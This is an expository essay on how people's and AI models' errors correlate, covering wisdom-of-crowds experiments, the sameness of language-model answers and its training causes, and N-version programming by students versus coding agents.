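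The three conjectures are also a selective sample, because they leave out a fourth favourite of Gasarch's, the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true. And in practical terms the experts were only slightly wrong. The new algorithm for 3SUM takes about n to the power 1.9992 steps instead of n². For a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the steps, before allowing for the extra work that complicated algorithms usually involve.

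The specialists had shared a mistaken expectation for decades, and none of them found the proof that corrected it, but their earlier beliefs did little to delay their acceptance of it once they saw it. OpenAI had a computer check the proof, then asked Williams to lead an outside review. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

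Gasarch has already suggested replacements for the disproved conjectures. One is that no algorithm can solve 3SUM in substantially fewer than n^1.5 steps. He expects this conjecture to last "until AI gives" a slightly faster algorithm.

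## What happens when people see each other's answers

Experts with different training can still make the same mistakes if they see one another's answers before settling on their own. Suppose five managers estimate the length of a building job that will end up taking 150 days. Before work starts, each manager sees all five estimates and moves their own halfway to the average.

| | Before | After |
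|---|---|---|
| Estimates (days) | 50, 70, 90, 110, 180 | 75, 85, 95, 105, 140 |
| Average estimate | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Squared error of the average | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Average squared error of one manager | 4,500 | 3,000 |

The group's average is still 50 days too low. But the spread has halved, so a client who sees only the revised estimates would think the managers largely agreed. The original range included the true figure of 150, and the new one stops at 140. However, four of the five managers are now closer to the truth.

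### Five guesses in a row

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested whether real groups behave like this. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked six questions about Switzerland, such as how long its border with Italy is and how many murders it had in 2006. The students answered each question five times in a row.

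For two questions, the students learned nothing about the rest of the group between answers. For another two they saw the average of the group's latest answers, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's answers from every earlier round. Any answer within 40% of the truth earned money, and closer answers earned more, so nobody profited from agreeing with the others. The students also rated their confidence after their first and fifth answers.

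In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' answers converged strongly when they saw one another's, but hardly at all when they worked alone. Seeing other answers did not significantly reduce the group's error, and the answers tended to shift so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range. The researchers gave a group 6 points if the truth lay between its two middle answers, fewer points the further out it lay, and 0 if it was outside the range of all 12 answers. Groups that shared information scored about one point lower than groups that did not, but their members gained more confidence.

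The group's error did decline slightly, especially when students saw the average, but this may be due to the particular questions asked. A few students guessed enormous numbers. For Switzerland's population density, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the ordinary average of all the first guesses was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the groups' error using the geometric mean, which was 132. The geometric mean was too low for all six questions, while the ordinary average, which the students saw, was too high. Moving toward the ordinary average brought the many low guesses closer to the truth.

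### Better individuals in an unimproved group

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that sharing information had made individual students more accurate and earned them more money. Their extra confidence therefore had some basis.

Rauhut and the rest of the original team accepted in *Reply to Farrell* (2011) that individuals had improved, but said this was to be expected. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the crowd's error stays the same and the variance of the estimates falls, the average individual error must fall too, as it did for the five managers. The students also could not have known they had improved, because they rated their confidence before learning the right answers. Rauhut was more worried about an outsider who consults a team of confident experts, sees that their answers still differ somewhat, and assumes the truth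 must lie in between.

Both sides can be right because they are concerned with different people. A student who wants the best answer for herself should look at what the others said, while a government that wants to know how uncertain its advisers are should collect their answers before they talk.

The benefit to individuals seems to be general. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed six experiments, including the one in Zurich, with 2,236 cases of a group answering a question. The spread of answers fell in 90% of cases and rose in 9%. Individuals were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, usually even when the group's average got worse. People who had been among the most accurate on other questions benefited about as much as everyone else.

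### When some people carry more weight

The managers' average stayed at 100 because they all moved by the same fraction. If the manager who said 180 had kept that estimate while the others moved halfway, the new average would have been 108, which is closer to the truth. If the manager who said 50 had been the one who didn't move, it would have been 95. In either case, the unmoved manager's first estimate has a weight of 28% in the new average, compared with 18% for each of the others.

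Pilgrim and Becker derive a formula for this shift. Measured in standard deviations of the first estimates, it equals

c × r

where c is the standard deviation of people's weights divided by their mean weight, and r is the correlation between people's weights and their first estimates. With the manager who said 180 holding out, c is 0.2 and r is 0.89, so the average rises by 0.18 standard deviations, or 8 days. If everyone has equal weight, c is zero and the average cannot move. If weights differ, the average improves when the people with extra weight pull it toward the truth, provided they don't pull it too far past.

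In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested this with online groups of 40 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, then had two chances to revise. In decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In centralised groups, one person saw the average answer of the other 39, and those 39 saw only that person's answer. A control group could revise without seeing anyone else's answers. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the first answers.

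| | Error of the group's average, first answer | Error of the group's average, third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person on the truth's side of the average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralised groups, in which nobody had a privileged position, improved in 12 of 13 trials. This was probably because people whose first answers were further from the truth revised them more, even after adjusting for how far their answers were from their neighbours'. More accurate people revised less, so they had more influence on the group's answer. The centralised groups could improve much more, but they could also get worse, depending on the central person's guess.

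Whether influence helps depends largely on whether the more influential people are more accurate. According to Pilgrim and Becker, the group's average gets worse when people whose answers are close to it have a stronger pull than the more accurate people. Giving the most accurate people too much influence can also do harm, because even the best member may be less accurate than the group's average. This account rests mainly on mathematics and the centralised groups, since the researchers could not measure how much influence each person had in most of the six experiments.

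Influence can help even if the influential person is no more accurate than anyone else. Suppose the right answer is 120, nine people guess 100, and one guesses 10,000. The average is 1,090. Giving extra weight to someone chosen at random will improve the average nine times out of ten, because it will usually reduce the weight of the guess of 10,000. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) used data from four experiments with 2,885 people and found that concentrated influence tended to help when the first answers included a long tail of very high guesses, and to hurt when they did not. A group could get the same protection from extreme guesses by using the median.

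Websites often show visitors the crowd's verdict before they give their own, which gives early answers extra weight. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, asked nearly 2,000 people up to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. Crowds did worse when participants saw the consensus so far than when they saw no one else's answers. Showing them the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made little difference. The last result suggests that confidence was not a very good guide to accuracy.

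### Learning whom to follow

A group can learn whose answers deserve more weight if it sees how well its members have done. In *The Wisdom of the Network* (Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018), about 1,400 people in groups of 12 judged how strongly two quantities were correlated in 20 scatter plots. Everyone in a group faced the same true correlation, but some saw clear plots while others saw plots with few points or misleading outliers, and nobody knew whose plots were clear. After ten rounds, the researchers reshuffled which members saw which quality of plot.

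In some groups, people could not change whom they followed. In others, they saw everyone's results after each round and could choose up to three members to follow. Over the whole experiment, the average answer of these flexible groups had 18% less error than that of the fixed groups. In the second half of each ten-round block, after people had had time to work out whom to follow, the error was 40% lower. Without feedback on results, groups that could change whom they followed did not improve over the rounds.

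The task favoured this kind of learning, because a person with clear plots kept them for ten rounds. Becker and colleagues found almost no such consistency in their own tasks, where the correlation between a person's errors on different types of question averaged about 0.03 to 0.04. Following whoever had guessed the calories best would therefore not have helped anyone count pennies. A weather office is probably closer to the scatter plots, because forecasters make the same kind of prediction daily and soon see the result. A committee that makes one large decision every few years can learn much less about whom to trust.

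### Talking for a minute

In most of these experiments, people saw each other's numbers but could not ask for the reasons behind them. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let participants talk. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

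When four groups each discussed a question and agreed on an answer, the average of their answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. An average of 1,400 separate answers contains very little noise, so most of its error must be shared bias, and discussion evidently removed some of that bias.

On questions people had not discussed, the average of their second answers was also better than the average of their first, but by less than 3%, so a second chance to think explains little of the gain. The researchers also could not reproduce the gain by combining the first answers with any of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident people. In a laboratory follow-up, 100 participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" the highest rating as a description of what they had done. This fits the failure of the simple rules,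 although people are not always good judges of how they reached a decision.

Discussion made answers within each group more alike, as in Zurich, but it pushed the groups further apart. The mean of revised answers from people in different groups therefore had, on average, 26% less error than the mean of the same number from people in one group. Five people from five groups did better after talking than the whole auditorium had done before. An organisation with 25 advisers might therefore do better to hold five separate discussions than one large one.

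*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate also corrected people's judgments in a more recent experiment with a different task, choosing between two competing statements.

### Agreement that was there from the start

People can also agree without influencing each other. Joseph Simmons and colleagues studied bets on American football in which a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than a set number of points, called the spread. Simoiu and colleagues recount that in over 90% of games, a majority of the thousands of people in a fantasy football league backed the favourite, although favourites and underdogs were equally likely to beat the spread. Simmons's team blamed strong intuitions that bettors were reluctant to give up. Some players may have read one another's picks or the same newspapers, but they could have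 agreed without doing so, because anyone who considers only which team is better, and not the harder question of whether it will beat the spread, will usually pick the favourite.

The Zurich students also shared a bias before they had any contact, since their first answers were typically too low on all six questions. Seeing other people's answers is unlikely to correct a bias that those people share, and can even make it worse. Simoiu and colleagues describe work by Asher Koriat in which group discussion improved accuracy when individuals were right more often than chance, but reduced it when they were right less often than chance.

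Influence and shared bias can produce the same correlation between people's errors but affect the group's accuracy very differently. Suppose five judges make independent errors and each has a squared error of 1. Their average has a squared error of 0.2. If each judge then moves halfway to the group's average, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.375. The effective number of judges falls from five to two, but the group's average is exactly as accurate as before. The effective number is one member's squared error divided by that of the group's average, and it fell only because each member's squared error dropped to 0.4.

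Now suppose the five judges never meet, but their errors have a correlation of 0.375 because of a shared bias. Each still has a squared error of 1, but their average has a squared error of 0.5, two and a half times as large as before. A researcher who knows only the correlation between people's final answers can't tell these cases apart. Economic forecasters, for example, can see the consensus while revising their predictions, so a high correlation between their errors does not prove that they would have made similar errors if they had worked alone.

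### Asking the same AI system

People who never meet can also influence one another indirectly, by taking advice from the same source. An essay in the newsletter The Slow Panic describes several experiments in which that source was an AI system. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had people in India and the United States write short passages on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Half used an autocomplete tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool's first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Many ignored these suggestions, but their writing still changed. Indians who wrote about biryani, a rice dish, without the tool mentioned nutmeg, lemon pickle and the dish's Mughal history, while those who used the tool called it rich and aromatic.

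Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had found a pattern in 2024 similar to the one among the students in Zurich. Readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from an AI system, but those stories were also more alike.

Shared AI advice does not always make people's ideas more alike. A 2025 experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues included more than 800 people from over 40 countries. Those who saw many AI-generated examples produced more diverse ideas as a group, though their individual ideas were no more creative. A range of examples may suggest several directions, whereas an autocomplete tool offers one continuation at a time.

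These experiments measured output homogeneity, the similarity among answers to questions with many acceptable answers. Two people who describe biryani in the same words haven't made a mistake. Studying chess comes closer to measuring errors, because some moves are better than others. Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert studied about 52,000 users of an online chess platform and found, in a paper revised in April 2026, that AI feedback made players' strategies less diverse. But strategies also become less diverse when players all stop using bad openings, so the finding doesn't show that the players now make the same mistakes.

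A shared adviser could nevertheless do more harm than a group's own average does. Suppose the five judges with independent errors each move halfway to the answer of an AI system that is as accurate as one of them and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Each judge's squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the squared error of their average rises from 0.2 to 0.3, because half of the AI's error is now in every answer. The AI is in the same position as the central person in a centralised group. With forty judges, the squared error of the average rises tenfold, from 0.025 to 0.256. It would rise unless the AI's squared error were no more than 7.5% of one judge's.

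As one remedy, The Slow Panic suggests that people form a view before they consult the model. If they also write it down, the group can average those first answers, and each person still benefits from the model's advice.

Groups whose members already make the same mistakes have less to lose by moving toward one AI's answer. If the errors of forty judges have a correlation of 0.8, as those of American growth forecasters do, the squared error of their average is about 0.8 times that of a single judge. If they all moved halfway to the same AI's answer, that figure would fall to about 0.45, provided that the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs. This condition is hard to meet because the AI learned economics from what economists wrote.

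## How varied the answers of language models are beside those of people

An adviser can make its users' answers alike only if it keeps giving the same advice, and language models often do. Asked to pick a random day of the week, the model Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time, compared with the 14% expected by chance, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on LessWrong. Gemma-3, asked to name cities, gives one of the same four in 75% of its answers. Copies of either model would favor the same answers.

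No weekday is a wrong answer here, so researchers can measure variety by counting how often each day is given. For a story or a piece of advice, they first have to decide how alike two texts are.

### Turning texts into numbers

Most studies compare answers using an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To compare two lists, researchers multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is the cosine similarity. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Texts that mean nearly the same thing score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Some studies report the cosine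 distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

Two texts can have a high similarity score without containing the same idea, because answers to one question share a topic, a language and usually a format, all of which raise the score. Kayser-Bril (2025) notes in *Are all LLMs the same?* that one meaning can be expressed in countless ways, while identical phrases can mean different things in different contexts. A low score can mislead too, because a model that breaks down and produces gibberish will look very diverse. Fifty mild rewordings of one idea can also have the same average similarity as forty copies of one idea plus ten quite different ideas, though a group looking for a new idea would much prefer the second set.

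A similarity of 0.8 therefore means little until we know what people would score on the same task.

### Three creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. In the alternative uses test, participants list creative uses for everyday objects such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and keep writing down the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the divergent association task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used seven models from seven different developers, so it measured variety among different models, not copies of one model.

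| | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.46 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| Forward flow | 0.53 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| Divergent association | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the distances. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 2.2 means that two randomly chosen people differ more than two randomly chosen models about 94% of the time, and an effect of 1.4 means that they do about 84% of the time.

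Individually, the models were about as creative as people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on forward flow. But their answers were similar to each other and often used the same words.

Part of the gap on the first test comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the effect fell from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still large. They also checked whether their participants had secretly used AI by comparing their answers with those of people who took the tests in person before chatbots became common. The two groups' answers were about equally varied.

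Using models from different companies added little variety. Five versions of Meta's Llama had an average distance of 0.441 on the alternative uses test, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models. Five models are too few to rule out a modest difference, but a manager who bought seven systems from seven suppliers would have got much less variety than they might expect.

### One model asked fifty times

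In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a group of copies of one model. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

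The best-known picture in the paper plots 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models. The metaphors seem to fall into two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests. The only baseline was the similarity between answers to different requests, about 0.11. Sensible answers to the same request would score higher whoever wrote them. Two people describing the same phone case, for example, would score far higher than one describing a phone case and another inventing a religion.

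Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter comparison from answers that Jiang's team had shared. They looked for pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers once with a clustering algorithm and once by having a language model label the main idea.

| | Sorted by clustering | Sorted by labels |
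|---|---|---|
| Median similarity of answers with different ideas | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Share of these pairs above 0.8 | 32% | 20% |

So a pair of answers can easily pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea. But Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request passed it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real, though the comparison with unrelated requests made it look much larger. Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more careful and calls the unrelated pairs only a reference for the scale.

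Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The next most common images were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used the river. In the original team's data, a river appeared in 90% of answers and weaving in only 3%.

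The answers therefore consist of one dominant image, the river, and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two groups, but this is hardly more varied. The rare images matter when a group needs only one member to think of something else. Ten answers picked at random from the 617 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one that avoided the river. However, the 617 answers came from a mixture of 15 models, and nobody has tested whether each model produces rare images on its own. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so they make models look more repetitive than they usually are.

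People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of human writers might do it nearly as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to test this, paying people for answers, but did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

### Human answers in thirteen languages

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people using 390 prompts in 13 languages, taken from an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had about three replies, each by a different person. The researchers had 23 models with downloadable weights answer each prompt 50 times.

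| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Of these studies, this one is the most useful for judging copies because it compares copies, different models and people on the same prompts. Replacing a copy with a different model closes about half of the gap in variety between copies and people.

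The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could have made them look more alike. Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting every answer to 500 characters and measuring how many four-character strings pairs of answers shared, which needs no embedding model. The gap between copies of one model and people hardly changed. It also appeared in all 13 languages. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, which the models handled poorly.

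Across models and languages, the better a model could translate into a language, the more repetitive its answers in that language were. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models with human writers and found that the models' answers were less varied. Similarly, larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Better models may therefore not give more varied answers.

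The human data include only three replies per prompt, so a single odd reply has a large effect on the result. No volunteer answered the same prompt fifty times, and one who did might well have repeated herself as much as a model does. The figure for people measures the variety of a group, which is the right comparison for an institution but is weak evidence of how inventive any one person is.

### What counts as reasonable

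Numerical answers can be compared without embeddings. American courts often ask whether someone acted reasonably, but the law seldom defines this exactly. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) turned the issue into 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the amount they considered reasonable, while the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. They also put each question to 26 models, 20 times per model, so the variation in the models' answers reflects both repeated sampling and differences between models.

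The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but their spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions and was usually narrower. Nearly all the models thought a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. When asked what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, whereas the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median.

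People's answers were sometimes less varied than the models'. For 22 of the questions, Patel and colleagues list how far a typical answer was from the median. The models' answers were more tightly grouped on 13 of these, people's were on five, and the two tied on four. On the question of how long the government may hold an immigrant before deportation, the typical distance was 60 days for models and 8 days for people.

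The models' typical answers also differed from people's. Their median answer for immigrant detention was 90 days, compared with 10 for people. The share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 5% in the models' answers and 15% in people's. The time an employer should be able to stop a former worker from joining a competitor was 12 months in the models' answers and 6 in people's. These questions have no correct answer, but a court that used the models to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable would get a biased result, however many copies it queried.

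Across all the questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men than of women, of white than of non-white respondents, of people over 45 than of younger people, and of graduates than of non-graduates. These differences were small overall and strong on only a few individual questions.

Opinion surveys give similar results. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT pose as respondents to an American election survey. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had earlier compared models' answers with opinion polls and found that the models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. A company that asks a thousand copies of a model to play a thousand customers could thus get a fair idea of the average customer but miss the unusual ones.

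### Why the answers are so alike

A *base model* is a language model that has only been trained to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally reward it for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check.

The popular explanation for why language models' answers vary less than people's is that the models are trained on human preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who compare answers favour familiar text, so training on their choices teaches the model to give typical answers.

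A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. In the standard mathematics of preference training, the model is rewarded for answers that raters like and penalized for moving away from the base model. Suppose raters give each answer a bonus proportional to the logarithm of its probability in the base model. The model then scores best by raising every probability to some power above 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This makes the rarest answers rarer even if raters don't dislike them. If the base model compares time to a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%, a power of 2 changes these figures to 78%, 20% and 2%. A power of 4 raises the river to 94%.

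In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a small model whose developers released it at every stage of training. On 15 tasks ranging from summaries to stories, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version, so their figures describe variety among copies of one model. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

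| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Checkable problems | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Trained only on rewards | – | – | – | 93% |

Both assistants, Think and Instruct, lost about two thirds of their variety, and lost more of it during fine-tuning on examples than during preference training. Think learned from the written reasoning of just two other AI models, which probably explains why it lost so much early. Instruct had a broader set of examples and kept more of its variety until preference training. It started from the fine-tuned Think version, so its first figure includes some recovered variety. Telling Think to skip its reasoning did not restore its variety.

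Other evidence suggests that variety is lost in the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety but preference training destroyed it. Results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that studies might disagree because the same stage can reduce variety by different amounts depending on the data.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, think the cause arises before models are trained as assistants. They asked base models, which haven't had that training, to complete the sentence "time is …" and got a wide range of images, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Two other base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

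They also tried to teach Llama a new metaphor by fine-tuning it. When the training examples included only one comparison of time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. The comparison had to appear five to seven times to change that. But a single example comparing time to a river made rivers even more common.

These findings are more compatible than they first appear. A base model learns from existing text to write in many voices, including that of a helpful assistant with conventional taste. Fine-tuning then makes it use that voice nearly all the time. If this is right, the repetition comes partly from human writing and partly from developers' choice of which writing to imitate. But the experiments covered only five metaphors and fairly small models, so they don't show that every kind of repetition starts this way.

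Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. A set of 16 stories from the Olmo base model amounted to about 7 different ones, compared with 2.6 for the finished assistants, but an AI judge preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time. The version trained only on rewards kept nearly all the variety in its stories and did no better than the base model. The Think version's vocabulary became more varied, so a reader who looked only at the wording could have thought its stories had too.

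### What widens the range

The easiest way to get more varied answers from the models is to change their instructions. In Wenger and Kenett's alternative uses test, the seven models had an average distance of 0.46 when told, as usual, to be a helpful assistant. Telling them to be imaginative raised it to 0.50. Telling them to be as bold as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised it to 0.58, which closed about 42% of the gap with people. Telling them to be bland and soulless also raised it, to 0.49, so part of the gain may come from any departure from the usual instruction.

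Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for a metaphor. The most effective gave the model the persona of a poet known for startling images. They measured variety by the effective number of independent directions in which the lists of numbers representing the metaphors differed. With the poet persona, this number rose from 17 to 29 for a single model and from 44 to 120 for all 15 models together.

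Those figures probably overstate the poet's effect on variety. When a language model labelled the ideas in the answers, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the model could classify. But the model could not classify 39–45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, up from 20% before, so the true change in ideas is uncertain.

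Other remedies show a copy what it or another copy has already written. In *NoveltyBench*, models gave more varied answers when they could see their earlier ones and had to produce another. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers at once, along with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers in one list worked about as well. A copy writing a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which copies working separately cannot do. This suggests that a copy collective could pass its answers around with an instruction to add something new. In the Zurich experiment, people's answers became more alike when they saw one another's, but they were trying to answer correctly rather than differently.

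Changing the model itself has had mixed results. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that, in the divergent association task, the ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of a typical model's output. Words such as "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in three separate model families. Adjusting the models' weights or internal activity reduced repetition within a model by only 2.4–6.6% on two other creativity tests. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a more favourable account of further training, and also treats excessive variety as a fault to correct.

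Switching languages is the least tested idea. Davey and colleagues found the smallest gap between copies and people in Basque (0.08) and the largest in Russian (0.27), but they compared answers only within each language and did not pool answers to the same question across 13 languages. Since the models were repetitive in every language, the pooled answers would be varied only if the models repeated different answers in each one.

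### Different answers with the same mistake

None of these studies measured whether variety makes mistakes less correlated. Ten copies with different personas can all wrongly say, in ten different styles, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. People who think of very different uses for a fork can likewise all give the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, that the ball costs 10 cents. Conversely, two economists may write almost identical reports but disagree about one number, and the average of their forecasts will benefit from that disagreement even though a comparison of the reports' embeddings would barely show it.

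When questions have right answers, less variety can be a sign that more of the answers are correct. On a set of school maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers from the finished Think model contained little more variety than one. That model solved 93% of the problems on a single attempt, while the more varied base model solved 56%, so some of the variety that training removed consisted of wrong answers.

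## Errors of people and of models on the same tasks

To test whether people's mistakes overlap less than AI systems' mistakes do, researchers need a task with right answers that both have attempted. One of the best examples is writing a program that decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat, which students did in the 1980s and AI systems did in 2026.

### Twenty-seven students and one specification

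*N-version programming* is a way of protecting software from its authors' mistakes. Several programmers write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and do so independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a missile program from the same specification. The program reads a set of radar positions, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and combines the results into a decision. Each version had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs that simulated real use. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less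 than 1% of the inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students blamed the result on casual programming and poor testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had never tested independence in their own data. Failures were also not independent in a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson added that programs can fail on the same input without sharing a fault. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. The students had mishandled the same difficult inputs in different ways.

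Voting still greatly reduced failures. The average student program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. In the NASA experiment, voting in threes cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. But in an earlier study of 18 programs, the rate fell only from 27% to 20%. That study's inputs were not random and may have been chosen to be difficult, so the gain from voting among human-written programs seems to depend heavily on how hard the inputs are.

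### The same program from AI systems

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five coding tools, which let a language model write files and run programs. They used 23 models and three programming languages, for 69 combinations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. The group therefore consisted mostly of different models, and any model that appeared more than once had written the program in a different language each time.

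Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the programs were very good, and 27 of them never failed. But Ron and colleagues' published counts imply that 16 programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, and that two others failed on those inputs and some others.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. Suppose two points are 10 km apart and the third is 1 km to the side of their midpoint. A circle with a radius of 5 km covers all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13 km. A program with this mistake can wrongly report that the points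 don't fit.

Programs written with different tools made the same mistake almost as often as programs written with the same tool. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of the 52 same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of the 158 different-tool pairs. Different-tool pairs were more likely to have failures with no positive correlation (32%, compared with 12% of same-tool pairs). Programs written with the same tool may not have used the same model, though the tools mostly ran models from a single company.

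The table compares the students' programs with the AI systems'. The numbers for independent failures are calculated from the published results.

| | Students | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 22% | 56% |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | 0.3 |

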